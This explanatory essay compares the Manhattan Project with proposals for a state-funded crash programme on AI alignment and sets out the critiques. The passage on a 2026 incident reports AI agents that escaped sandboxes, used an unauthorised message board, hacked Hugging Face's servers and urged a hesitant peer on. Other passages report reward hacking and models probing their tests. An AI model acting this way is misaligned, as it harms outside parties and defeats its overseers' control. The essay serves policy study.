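# Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI alignment, and where the comparison breaks down

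## The Manhattan Project and the alignment problem in outline

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme (1942 to 1946) in which the United States, with British and Canadian participation, built the first atomic bombs. Alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the aims people intend. People disagree about whose aims those should be and how to recognise success. Since 2022, writers and policy analysts have asked governments to fund a crash programme on alignment, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A crash programme spends far more than normal, and accepts waste, to reach a set goal sooner.

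### From fission to the bomb, 1938 to 1945

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei. Most elements turn into a close neighbour in the periodic table when bombarded this way, but uranium seemed to turn into much lighter elements, according to *nuclear fission*, a timeline from the American Institute of Physics. The nucleus had split, releasing energy and neutrons that might split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which made a bomb conceivable.

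*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes a hesitant start. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" and that he believed Germany was backing the research. The letter took more than two months to reach Roosevelt. He worried about the money at first, but changed his mind over breakfast the next morning and appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The committee's work led to the first funding, $6,000, in February 1940.

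For the next year and a half the work stayed mostly in university laboratories. Vannevar Bush, the science administrator who took charge of it in June 1940, wanted to know whether uranium could matter in a war he expected the United States to join. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in 1941 disappointed him because the first ruled out a bomb before 1945 and the second offered no prospect of immediate application. Then he received a report from Britain's MAUD Committee, which estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that best sustains a chain reaction, would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

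Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to come back before starting production, though chronologies sometimes give this as the day the President approved the bomb. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28, 1942, more than a year after the United States had entered the war. In Gosling's judgement, each commitment grew out of smaller ones before it, and no single decision created the project.

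The Army, by then in charge, set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 under Colonel James Marshall, who knew no nuclear physics and delayed buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. On September 17 the Army gave the whole effort to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had moved to get the Tennessee land and had won the project a higher priority for scarce materials. On December 1 he told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building plants that depended on a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first one the next day.

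Three sites divided the work. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Hanford, in Washington state, used large reactors to make plutonium, a man-made element that also splits. Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the weapons. In July 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon its simpler plutonium design because an impurity in the reactor-made plutonium would have set the bomb off too early. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with shaped explosives, and his staff tried it at the Trinity test on July 16, 1945. They were confident enough in the uranium bomb to let it be used untested.

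That bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, and the plutonium bomb struck Nagasaki on August 9. About 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima by the end of the year, and about 70,000 in Nagasaki by January 1946. Japan surrendered on August 14. Germany, whose supposed lead had driven the effort, had already surrendered in May. Its programme never came remotely close to a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's history of the Einstein letter, but the Allies did not learn this until late 1944.

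### One client, one goal, one manager

The project had one client, the President, and money would come as long as Groves had White House backing. A small Top Policy Group, which included the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff, settled the broad questions, and a committee with members from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office oversaw the work. Groves was in charge of everything below that level.

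It also had one goal, to build a bomb in time to use it in the war, and Groves judged each choice by that goal. In October 1942, when the Chicago scientists could not agree on a reactor design, he gave them a week to decide. Gosling reports that Groves thought a wrong decision was better than no decision and that time was worth more than money. He expected scientists to drop any research that had no direct bearing on the weapon, however interesting.

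Industrial companies did most of the building. The engineering firm Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, and the Tennessee Eastman Corporation operated it. DuPont built Hanford. The company was still sensitive about charges of profiteering in the First World War, so it took one dollar over its costs, promised to leave the bomb business afterwards and offered its patents to the government. When copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge ran short, the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury.

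Groves and his advisers saved time by skipping the pilot plant, the small trial version normally built between the laboratory and the factory, but this led to failures. The first electromagnetic units at Oak Ridge leaked, shook out of line and shorted out, and in December 1943 Groves shut the first set down and sent its coils back to the manufacturer. Secrecy helped him by letting him make such decisions with little regard for peacetime politics, in a programme that employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost some $2.2 billion. Many of those people learned from the radio, after Hiroshima, what they had been making.

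Control of the Manhattan Project was not completely centralized, though. Roosevelt had told Bush's people to keep the Navy out, so the Navy pursued its own method of enriching uranium, which Groves knew little about until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then gave a contractor ninety days to get a much larger copy of the Navy's plant running at Oak Ridge. Scientists in Chicago complained that their laboratory was turning into a subsidiary of DuPont. Still, the arrangement gave someone the authority to settle disputes.

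### What alignment means

Trainers shape much of a modern AI system's behaviour through reinforcement learning. They score each attempt at a task with a number, the reward, and a procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. But the reward is only a stand-in for what the trainers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from a decade earlier, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game. A person would assume the goal was to finish the course, but the program was rewarded for hitting targets along the way, and it learned to collect the same few targets repeatedly without ever finishing.

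The training raised the score, as designed, but the score did not match what the designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system completes a task in an unintended way that brings a higher reward or makes the reward easier to get. It is one form of misalignment, and it shows why alignment is separate from capabilities, meaning what a system is able to do. More skill would only have made the boat program circle more efficiently.

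In a simple game, a person can watch the boat, see the loop and rewrite the reward. This gets harder as tasks grow longer and systems find shortcuts their trainers had not imagined. Most reward hacks OpenAI observes are still simple, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a codebase's version history. But the company reports that the hacks have become more complex as its models have become more capable. In one case, a model asked to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in its testing interface, used it to reach the original program, copied that program into its answer and received a high reward.

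The particular shortcut matters less here than whether it is rewarded, because training strengthens shortcuts that score well. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment, such as searching for hidden files or grading code, became more frequent during one training run, and it thinks this may have affected the resulting model's later behavior. This finding comes from OpenAI's review of its own models, and the causal link is uncertain.

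Greater capability may not solve the problem, even though a more capable system should better understand what people want. In the software case, the reasoning the model wrote before acting included the question of whether copying the package was allowed, and the model copied it anyway. A system can represent a rule and still follow the reward. A more capable system can also do more in pursuit of that reward.

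### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a version of this happened outside the laboratory, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no connection to the internet or to agents on other tasks. The safeguards were lighter than those on OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to see what the models could do.

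The agents got round the isolation. They used a shared software store as a message board, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Most of this activity came from an internal research model not intended for release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

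So far as the records show, the agents were motivated by the test score. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. The agents seldom gave up, and some looked for solutions on other companies' machines. Most already had the correct answer, which they had obtained by cheating. After reading the public description of the evaluation, they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's internal grader did not check this, so the break-in did nothing to raise their scores.

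OpenAI attributes the episode to four patterns: reward hacking, refusing to give up on hopeless tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, noting that the task did not call for harming outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the board with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI attributed the breach to alignment as much as to security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Stronger isolation would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but it would have left them just as ready to go outside their task. OpenAI also had chances to act. Its staff had seen the message board and the agents' forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did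 not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals that the company missed or did not act on.

The agents had instructions to find and use security flaws, so the episode is weaker evidence about models that draft letters or write ordinary code. Much of the story also comes from OpenAI, the company at fault, which checked its findings with the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their work to the events of July 7 to 13. The account of how the behaviour arose in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

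Even so, the incident moved alignment from research papers into the general news. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that preventing another would take sustained investment in alignment and control, along with slower work on capabilities where safeguards lagged. Anyone who thinks private companies will not make that investment quickly enough would naturally ask the state to make it.

### Three things people mean by "a Manhattan Project for AI"

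Nuclear history is a common source of ideas about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it, and mentions proposals for an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a shared research centre like the European physics laboratory CERN, and a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project. The programmes proposed under the name "Manhattan Project" would produce quite different things.

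The Manhattan Project comparison is best known as a case for building more powerful AI. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI and acquire it. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In this comparison China takes Germany's place as the rival, and success would mean having the strongest system first.

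People also use the phrase for a government programme that would pool computers, data and laboratories so that AI systems could speed up research in fields such as physics or medicine. Such a programme might use existing AI models with little change, and it would not need to address how to make them safer.

People who call for a crash programme on alignment want a concentrated public effort to make AI safe. It would produce knowledge of how to get a powerful system to do what people intend. In principle, a government could fund this work without building the most powerful system itself. In practice, the researchers would need capable models to study, and the programme would need much the same people and computers as a race for capabilities.

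## The case for a state-backed crash programme on alignment

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote the most detailed of these proposals in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He first made the case in Politico's *We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* and set out the design a week later in the foundation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He admitted that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché of American politics, but thought AI was the rare case that deserved one. He expected very powerful systems within a few years and thought that, without assurances of control, they could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

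### What Hammond asked for

Hammond gave the project five functions:

1. Officials would bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and head off an arms race between them.
2. The companies' experts would help the government build its own data centres under the highest security, with an air gap, a deliberate disconnection from outside networks that would keep a powerful AI from escaping onto the internet.
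3. The government would compel those companies to work together on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
4. Academics and other outside scientists would get testbeds for studying the insides of large models.
5. Government departments would get a cloud platform for training their own models, which would protect sensitive data and serve as a hedge against corporate power.

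He wanted a compulsory joint venture rather than another White House meeting with chief executives. Officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would oversee it.

The venture would first have to settle which work it covered, and Hammond proposed sorting research into graded safety levels, an idea he borrowed from biology laboratories. Green research, which uses or extends existing models at low risk, would continue as before, and he thought it included almost all commercial work. Orange covered medium-risk research, such as training a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. A company doing this work would have to disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) to itself. Red covered high-risk research, which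 he compared with gain-of-function experiments, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. This tier would include the largest training runs, which companies could carry out only in the government's data centres.

Officials could sort projects by the amount of computing used in training, and lower the threshold whenever someone found a more efficient method. The disclosure rules would bind every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the venture. Leading commercial models are now far stronger than GPT-4, so Hammond's examples, taken literally, would put them all in the orange or red tier. He expected officials to revise the tiers, but leaving ordinary products alone today would require much higher cutoffs.

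Hammond chose the analogy because he did not want to slow AI down. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hammond replied that the Manhattan Project "didn't seek to decelerate the construction of atomic weaponry, but to master it." He wanted the government to spend several billion dollars on models far stronger than companies could profitably build, including some suspected to be dangerous. He saw no other way to learn what such systems can do years before they reach the market. Researchers could push a model until it showed deception or power-seeking, and could even train models to be bad on purpose, which he considered too risky for a private company.

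The obvious danger is that one of these runs produces a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Hammond accepted that risk. He argued that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, either everyone will die anyway or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting AI development down. The argument works only if the disaster would also happen without the project. Hammond believed it would, because he thought only an implausible worldwide crackdown could stop AI from reaching that level. Someone who thinks governments could agree on a pause has no reason to accept the risk.

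Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for the secured data centres. An air gap would have removed the link through which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. An air gap would have contained these models too.

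### Four other versions

Later in May 2023, *Why we need a “Manhattan Project” for A.I. safety*, written by a University of Chicago sociologist and published in Salon, made a similar appeal. It proposed an international "San Francisco Project", named after the industry's home city, that would be even more ambitious than the original. The writer found a pause attractive but politically infeasible, given the profits at stake and the difficulty of regulating software, and concluded that governments should instead fund a great deal of safety research. The project could be a single air-gapped facility, a set of large grants to university laboratories, or prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. Whatever its form, it had to work only on safety and alignment, or it would also speed up dangerous research.

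Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, wrote *How Trump can make AI safe* for the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the time Donald Trump returned to office. He started from the congressional commission's call to race China to advanced AI and agreed that it was urgent. But he argued that an AI system nobody can control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would, so the programme should also put far more money into neglected, unconventional approaches to alignment, pursuing several at once.

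The oldest of these proposals was made to a philanthropic fund, not a government. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invited ideas for large projects. One entry, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, proposed an institute where hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers would work full-time, with computers to match those of the leading companies. The institute would also offer top capabilities researchers good wages and the freedom to choose their work, partly to draw them away from the companies. One reader liked the idea but doubted the name, because people closely associate the Manhattan Project with offensive weapons.

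Don Byrd's *A+AI* (2024), a survey of threats from algorithms and AI, called for a crash project with broader aims. In the near term, it would make today's language models more reliable and easier to explain, and improve the detection of faked images and audio. Alignment was the longer-term goal. Byrd wanted international control, for example through the network of AI safety institutes that several governments were then setting up. He thought the project would need thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands, but conceded that their task was less clear than that of the bomb's builders. He would therefore start with a small team, including philosophers, to work out what needed doing, and then expand quickly.

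| Proposal | Who pays | Who runs it | What it produces | Stance on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation | US government | Officials at the Department of Energy or a similar agency, with companies compelled to join | Secured data centres, safety protocols, early knowledge of dangerous models | Build stronger models under guard |
| San Francisco Project, Salon | Governments jointly | Left open: one facility, university laboratories or a prize scheme | A technical method for building safe AI | Work on safety and alignment only |
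| Rosenblatt, Las Vegas Review-Journal | US government, alongside private efforts | Not specified | Breakthroughs from several neglected approaches | Pursue capabilities and alignment together |
| Alignment institute | A private philanthropic fund | A new institute | Alignment research and newly trained researchers | Hire capabilities researchers away from companies |
| Byrd | Governments | An international body | More reliable models, alignment research, detection of fakes | Test a dangerous system in isolation; a freeze is unrealistic |

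Proposals that share this name sometimes conflict. Rosenblatt wants lasting American dominance, for instance, while Byrd would not let any one country control the project.

### The argument they share

The proposals all start from the belief that time is short. Hammond cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users had moved their forecast for "weak" general AI from around 2040 to 2026 in two years. The term refers to a system able to compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks. Rosenblatt cited OpenAI employees who thought AI could replace most intellectual work within 18 months. The Salon writer gave a longer timeline, reporting that most researchers expected general AI by 2060.

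These differences matter because a crash programme suits only some of the dates. If the danger is decades away, ordinary research funding has time to work. If it is a year or two away, a new institute will probably not finish anything useful. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) describes a plan to pay people such as top mathematicians perhaps $5 million each to work on alignment for a year, which Colbourn thought might be a precursor to a Manhattan Project. He had spent a year on the plan, but by the time he published it, after GPT-4 came out, he had decided it was too late for this to be the best option. He still wanted someone to try it, but he put a worldwide moratorium first. His worry is more pressing now that the models of 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst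 harms* (2026), solve complex problems independently and write their own internal code.

Advocates also argue that companies will not pay for enough alignment work. Hammond called this a market failure, and his main example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The work takes a lot of labour, and few researchers have both unrestricted access to large models and the computers to study them. Companies could train models that are easier to understand, but these would perform worse for the money, and he saw nobody rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them. To show how far understanding lagged, he cited OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons, or basic computing units, of its much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 neurons got explanations that accounted for at least 80% of their behaviour. The method also needs a stronger model to explain a weaker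 one, so it cannot explain the strongest model of the day.

A company that learned how to control very capable systems would make everyone safer, including its competitors, but would collect only a small part of that benefit. It keeps much more of the profit from a more capable product, so even a company whose managers sincerely care about safety will tend to spend too little on alignment.

Using figures from 2022, Byrd estimated that the world had about 500 AI safety researchers and between 50,000 and 100,000 other AI researchers, or at least 100 for each one working on safety. He also quoted an appeal by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. If staff were divided in the same proportion, safety would need at least fifty times as many researchers as Byrd estimated.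 These figures are rough and several years old.

Companies profit from some alignment work, though, because customers do not want software that ignores instructions. Rosenblatt claims that the best alignment research makes systems more capable. If he is right, companies have a good reason to fund it themselves, which weakens his case for public money. That case is stronger for research that will pay off only with systems far more advanced than those now on sale. People inside the companies admit that this work is unfinished. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes both him and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough.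 Neither blamed a lack of money, so their remarks are better evidence that the problem is unsolved than that it is underfunded.

Hammond argued that a state should pay, rather than a rich donor, because only a government would buy training runs with no obvious commercial value. A government, unlike a donor, can also compel companies to take part. The history of the private plans supports his case a little. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Future Fund collapsed with it. Colbourn, who was about to publish at the time, also asked privately whether any well-placed person or organisation would take on his plan, and found nobody. FTX failed for reasons unrelated to AI, but its collapse showed how quickly a field that depends on a few donors can lose its funding.

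The proposals accept waste in exchange for speed, as Leslie Groves did when he skipped pilot plants. Rosenblatt would fund many unusual ideas at once, knowing that most may fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wants an indefinite freeze on AI development, objected to plans of this kind in a passage Colbourn reprints. He argued that famous scientists mostly come from fields where anyone can quickly see whether a result is right. In alignment, he said, they would not know what the real difficulties are, and their funders could not tell good work from bad. Colbourn replied that somebody should test this while there was still time.

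Yudkowsky's objection is serious because wasteful spending helps only if the people spending the money can recognise the waste. Groves could see that the magnets at Oak Ridge had failed, but a funder who cannot tell that a line of alignment research has failed will keep paying for it. Hammond's remedy was to give existing groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center a large say in the priorities, or to recruit them to run the project. Salon's prize would pay only for a solution, but someone would still have to judge whether an entry solved the problem.

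### Calls since the Hugging Face incident

By autumn 2026, far more people shared the alarm behind these proposals. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, the leaders of rival labs agreed that it was time to slow down. Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

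Coxon did not ask for a crash programme. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which printed much of his resignation statement, reports that he thought anyone trying to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily sure that no better path exists. He put more hope in agreements between American labs to coordinate their pace, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He was criticising private companies and might judge a public programme less harshly, but his objection to haste applies to both.

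Most of the political response has also been about restraint. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* lists the summer's main ideas as government powers to shut down dangerous systems, a new international body to coordinate the containment of AI risks, and a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The bills would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

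Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reviews what members may now try to pass. Besides the ban, the law firm describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. By the firm's account, these bills put duties on companies, and none pays for alignment research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced another plan, which three House members from both parties published on November 19. Trump could also veto any strong bill, and an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in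 the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks those numbers will be hard to reach at today's level of concern.

There was no known bill for a crash programme on alignment as of early December 2026. In June, a House committee advanced a more modest bill that would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office for AI standards and safety, into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

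The US government has shown that it can spend on AI quickly when it wants to. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. Trump launched it in November 2025, and by the following July federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and the department had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Officials described its urgency and ambition as comparable to the Manhattan Project's, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Hammond had suggested housing his project in the same department.

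Canada and Germany have come closer to what the proposals ask for. In September 2026 they gave C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", which is meant to monitor other AI systems and keep them within limits. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computers in Canada. Bengio also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so he evidently sees no conflict between slowing AI and funding alignment research. Unlike Hammond's plan, the grant gives LawZero no power over the companies, and unlike Rosenblatt's, it puts the money into one organisation's approach.

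## The case that the analogy fails

Some critics of the Manhattan Project comparison think researchers still know too little about alignment for a crash programme to work, though a few years of good research could change that. Others think alignment is the wrong kind of problem for the comparison, in which case waiting would not help.

### A field that is not ready

The argument about readiness goes back at least to van Merwijk's *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022). He imagined a project that started late, when AI scientists and officials had realised that somebody would build general AI within months or years and that the result would probably be catastrophic. He then worked backwards to what the project would need. He did not claim that such a project was likely or desirable.

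A Manhattan Project for AI alignment would have a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and dozens of top AI scientists would join. They would start with a small set of concepts, theories and tools that formed a rough roadmap, and everyone involved would agree on why unsafe general AI threatened human existence. A government could supply the money, but van Merwijk thought that the roadmap and the agreement were missing and that money could not produce them quickly. He doubted that even 40 highly motivated, well-financed top scientists could solve the problem in a few years, partly because it is hard to divide conceptual work among many people. New ideas often depend on earlier ones, whereas two teams can build two halves of a factory at the same time.

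One reader replied by explaining why the bomb was easier to plan. In simplified form, the planners had two unknowns, the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needed and the rate at which a plant could separate it. Dividing the first by the second gave the time to a bomb. Rough estimates of the amount differed by a factor of ten, so the answer ranged from one year to ten. This account is too simple, and although the reader also wrote that electromagnetic separation basically worked as designed, the first units at Oak Ridge leaked and shorted out. But even with a tenfold error, the planners had a calculation they could do and improve by measurement, whereas nobody has a comparable calculation for alignment.

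Van Merwijk's other worry, that few leading scientists would want to join, looks weaker now. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The danger has probably become easier to explain to possible recruits since the Hugging Face incident.

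Agreement on what the problem is has come more slowly. Many of the safety specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them disagreed than the interviewer had expected. Specialists also disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the obvious definition, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, conflicts with the way safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

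The bomb's builders also disagreed, but when Groves hurried the Chicago scientists into choosing a reactor design, they all wanted a reactor that made plutonium. A poor choice would have wasted time and money without changing the goal. If a manager settled by decree what alignment means, the whole programme could end up working on the wrong problem.

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written by Martin and Halina in about 2019, makes a broader historical case. It concerns crash programmes to build general AI, so its points apply to alignment only in part, but two carry over well. By 1942 the bomb project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and it had to do very little new nuclear physics. It also had a clear technical goal, and after the Trinity test everyone knew they had reached it. Martin and Halina call crash funding for a field whose principles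 are unknown or in flux "a much riskier investment".

Their other three points concern the circumstances of the war. Refugees from Central Europe had brought much of the world's nuclear expertise to the United States, and the war let the government gather nearly all the relevant talent to work toward one goal. The government spent about $30 billion, in 2019 dollars, on a single project. And the scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

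Some of this argument is dated. Martin and Halina wrote that worries about AI did not reach the scale of the Nazi threat, and many people inside the AI companies would now disagree. A government could change some of these circumstances. Hammond's compulsory joint venture, for example, would bring together experts who now work for competitors. But Martin and Halina doubt that many AI advocates would accept the rest of the wartime arrangement, in which the state took experts from their jobs and kept them in a remote laboratory under strict secrecy.

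These objections apply to a programme with one goal and a short deadline, but not to spending a lot of money on alignment, since a field without a roadmap needs research to produce one. Van Merwijk himself wanted two kinds of further work before the big project. The first would make the danger clearer, so that top scientists could be persuaded to join and would agree on the problem. The second would narrow the possible approaches until a large team could develop one quickly.

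Another reader of his post hoped to gain time with a demonstration. Researchers would learn to read a general AI's internal beliefs, then check whether it believed that giving it internet access would lead to catastrophe. If so, governments might fund a worldwide effort and restrict AI firmly enough to give alignment researchers 30 years instead of five. The Hugging Face incident has had some of this persuasive effect by accident, but researchers have not gained the extra years.

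### Five assumptions about the problem

The philosophers Friederich and Dung make the deeper objection in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (*Mind & Language*, 2026). They are responding to the common suggestion that people should "solve the alignment problem" before autonomous, generally intelligent systems can take control of human affairs. They argue that this talk often presents alignment as binary, a natural kind, mainly technical and scientific, realistically achievable, or clearly operationalizable (able to be turned into something researchers can measure), and that each of these assumptions may be false. Other writers give detailed reasons to doubt the assumptions, though each also has a defence.

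Having the bomb is roughly a yes-or-no matter, whereas alignment seems to come in degrees. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* draws a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, where "you either have them or you don't", and AI, whose strategic value rises by degrees. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that rare failures add up when people use a system on a large scale. A system that oversteps its instructions once in every million actions will do so about a thousand times in a billion actions, and it is unclear whether anyone should call it aligned.

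Defenders of the analogy can reply that the consequences may be binary even if alignment is a matter of degree, since a single failure by a superintelligence might be irreversible. Dam engineers also deal in degrees of risk, and they still have to decide whether a dam is safe enough to fill. An alignment programme could similarly work towards a threshold, provided somebody had the authority to set it.

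A natural kind is a category that exists in nature however people choose to sort things. Every atom of uranium-235 has the same make-up, so what physicists learned from a speck of it held for the whole bomb. Alignment may be more like the category "weed", which groups plants only because gardeners do not want them. Großmann distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Other failures appear only when several systems interact. Researchers might solve one of these problems without solving the others.

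Yet gardeners do control weeds, using different methods for different plants. A programme could likewise give each alignment problem its own team, which would change its structure more than its size. The failures may also share a cause. OpenAI suspects that a habit of probing tests carried over from training into later behaviour, which would be consistent with a shared cause. If habits spread this way, alignment may be closer to a natural kind than the sceptics think.

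The assumption that alignment is mainly technical is the most widely disputed. Großmann gives the example of researchers who, in removing bias from language software, removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide for themselves which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning, because the mathematics could not settle it. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that such judgements strongly shape alignment research and that the field handles them badly. He wants researchers to be open about them and to let outsiders, including the public, examine them.

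Some people reply that researchers can do the technical work first and leave the question of values to others, but *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) reports that the philosopher Iason Gabriel doubts this. Different alignment targets need different data, which vary in cost and reliability, and some moral theories may suit current machine learning methods better than others. The choice of target therefore affects which technical approach makes sense.

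A better defence is that much of the technical problem remains even when nobody disputes the target. The same paper notes that aligning a system with a single person is already hard. In the Hugging Face break-in, one agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Nobody needed a theory of human values to see what had gone wrong. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* defends this narrow meaning of "solving alignment", which leaves out whom the system should obey, but admits that it is "arguably useless". That is too harsh, since a system must follow somebody's instructions to be useful at all. But a programme staffed only by engineers would leave open who may direct the system it built.

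Großmann goes furthest in questioning whether alignment is achievable. He cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks, which means that no known method stays fast as the networks grow. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can give the right answer in every case. No finite number of tests can certify the property when the range of possible inputs is unlimited.

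These results are about the worst case. Computer scientists have long known that they cannot verify every program, but they still verify particular ones, often by writing them so that they are easy to check. Großmann accepts that the proofs do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. He does rule out a general guarantee for systems that people use in open-ended ways. A programme that promised such a guarantee would probably fail, but it could still look for designs that people can check. If even that proves impossible, as the pessimists expect, the finding would be worth the money, because it would be a strong reason to stop building more powerful systems.

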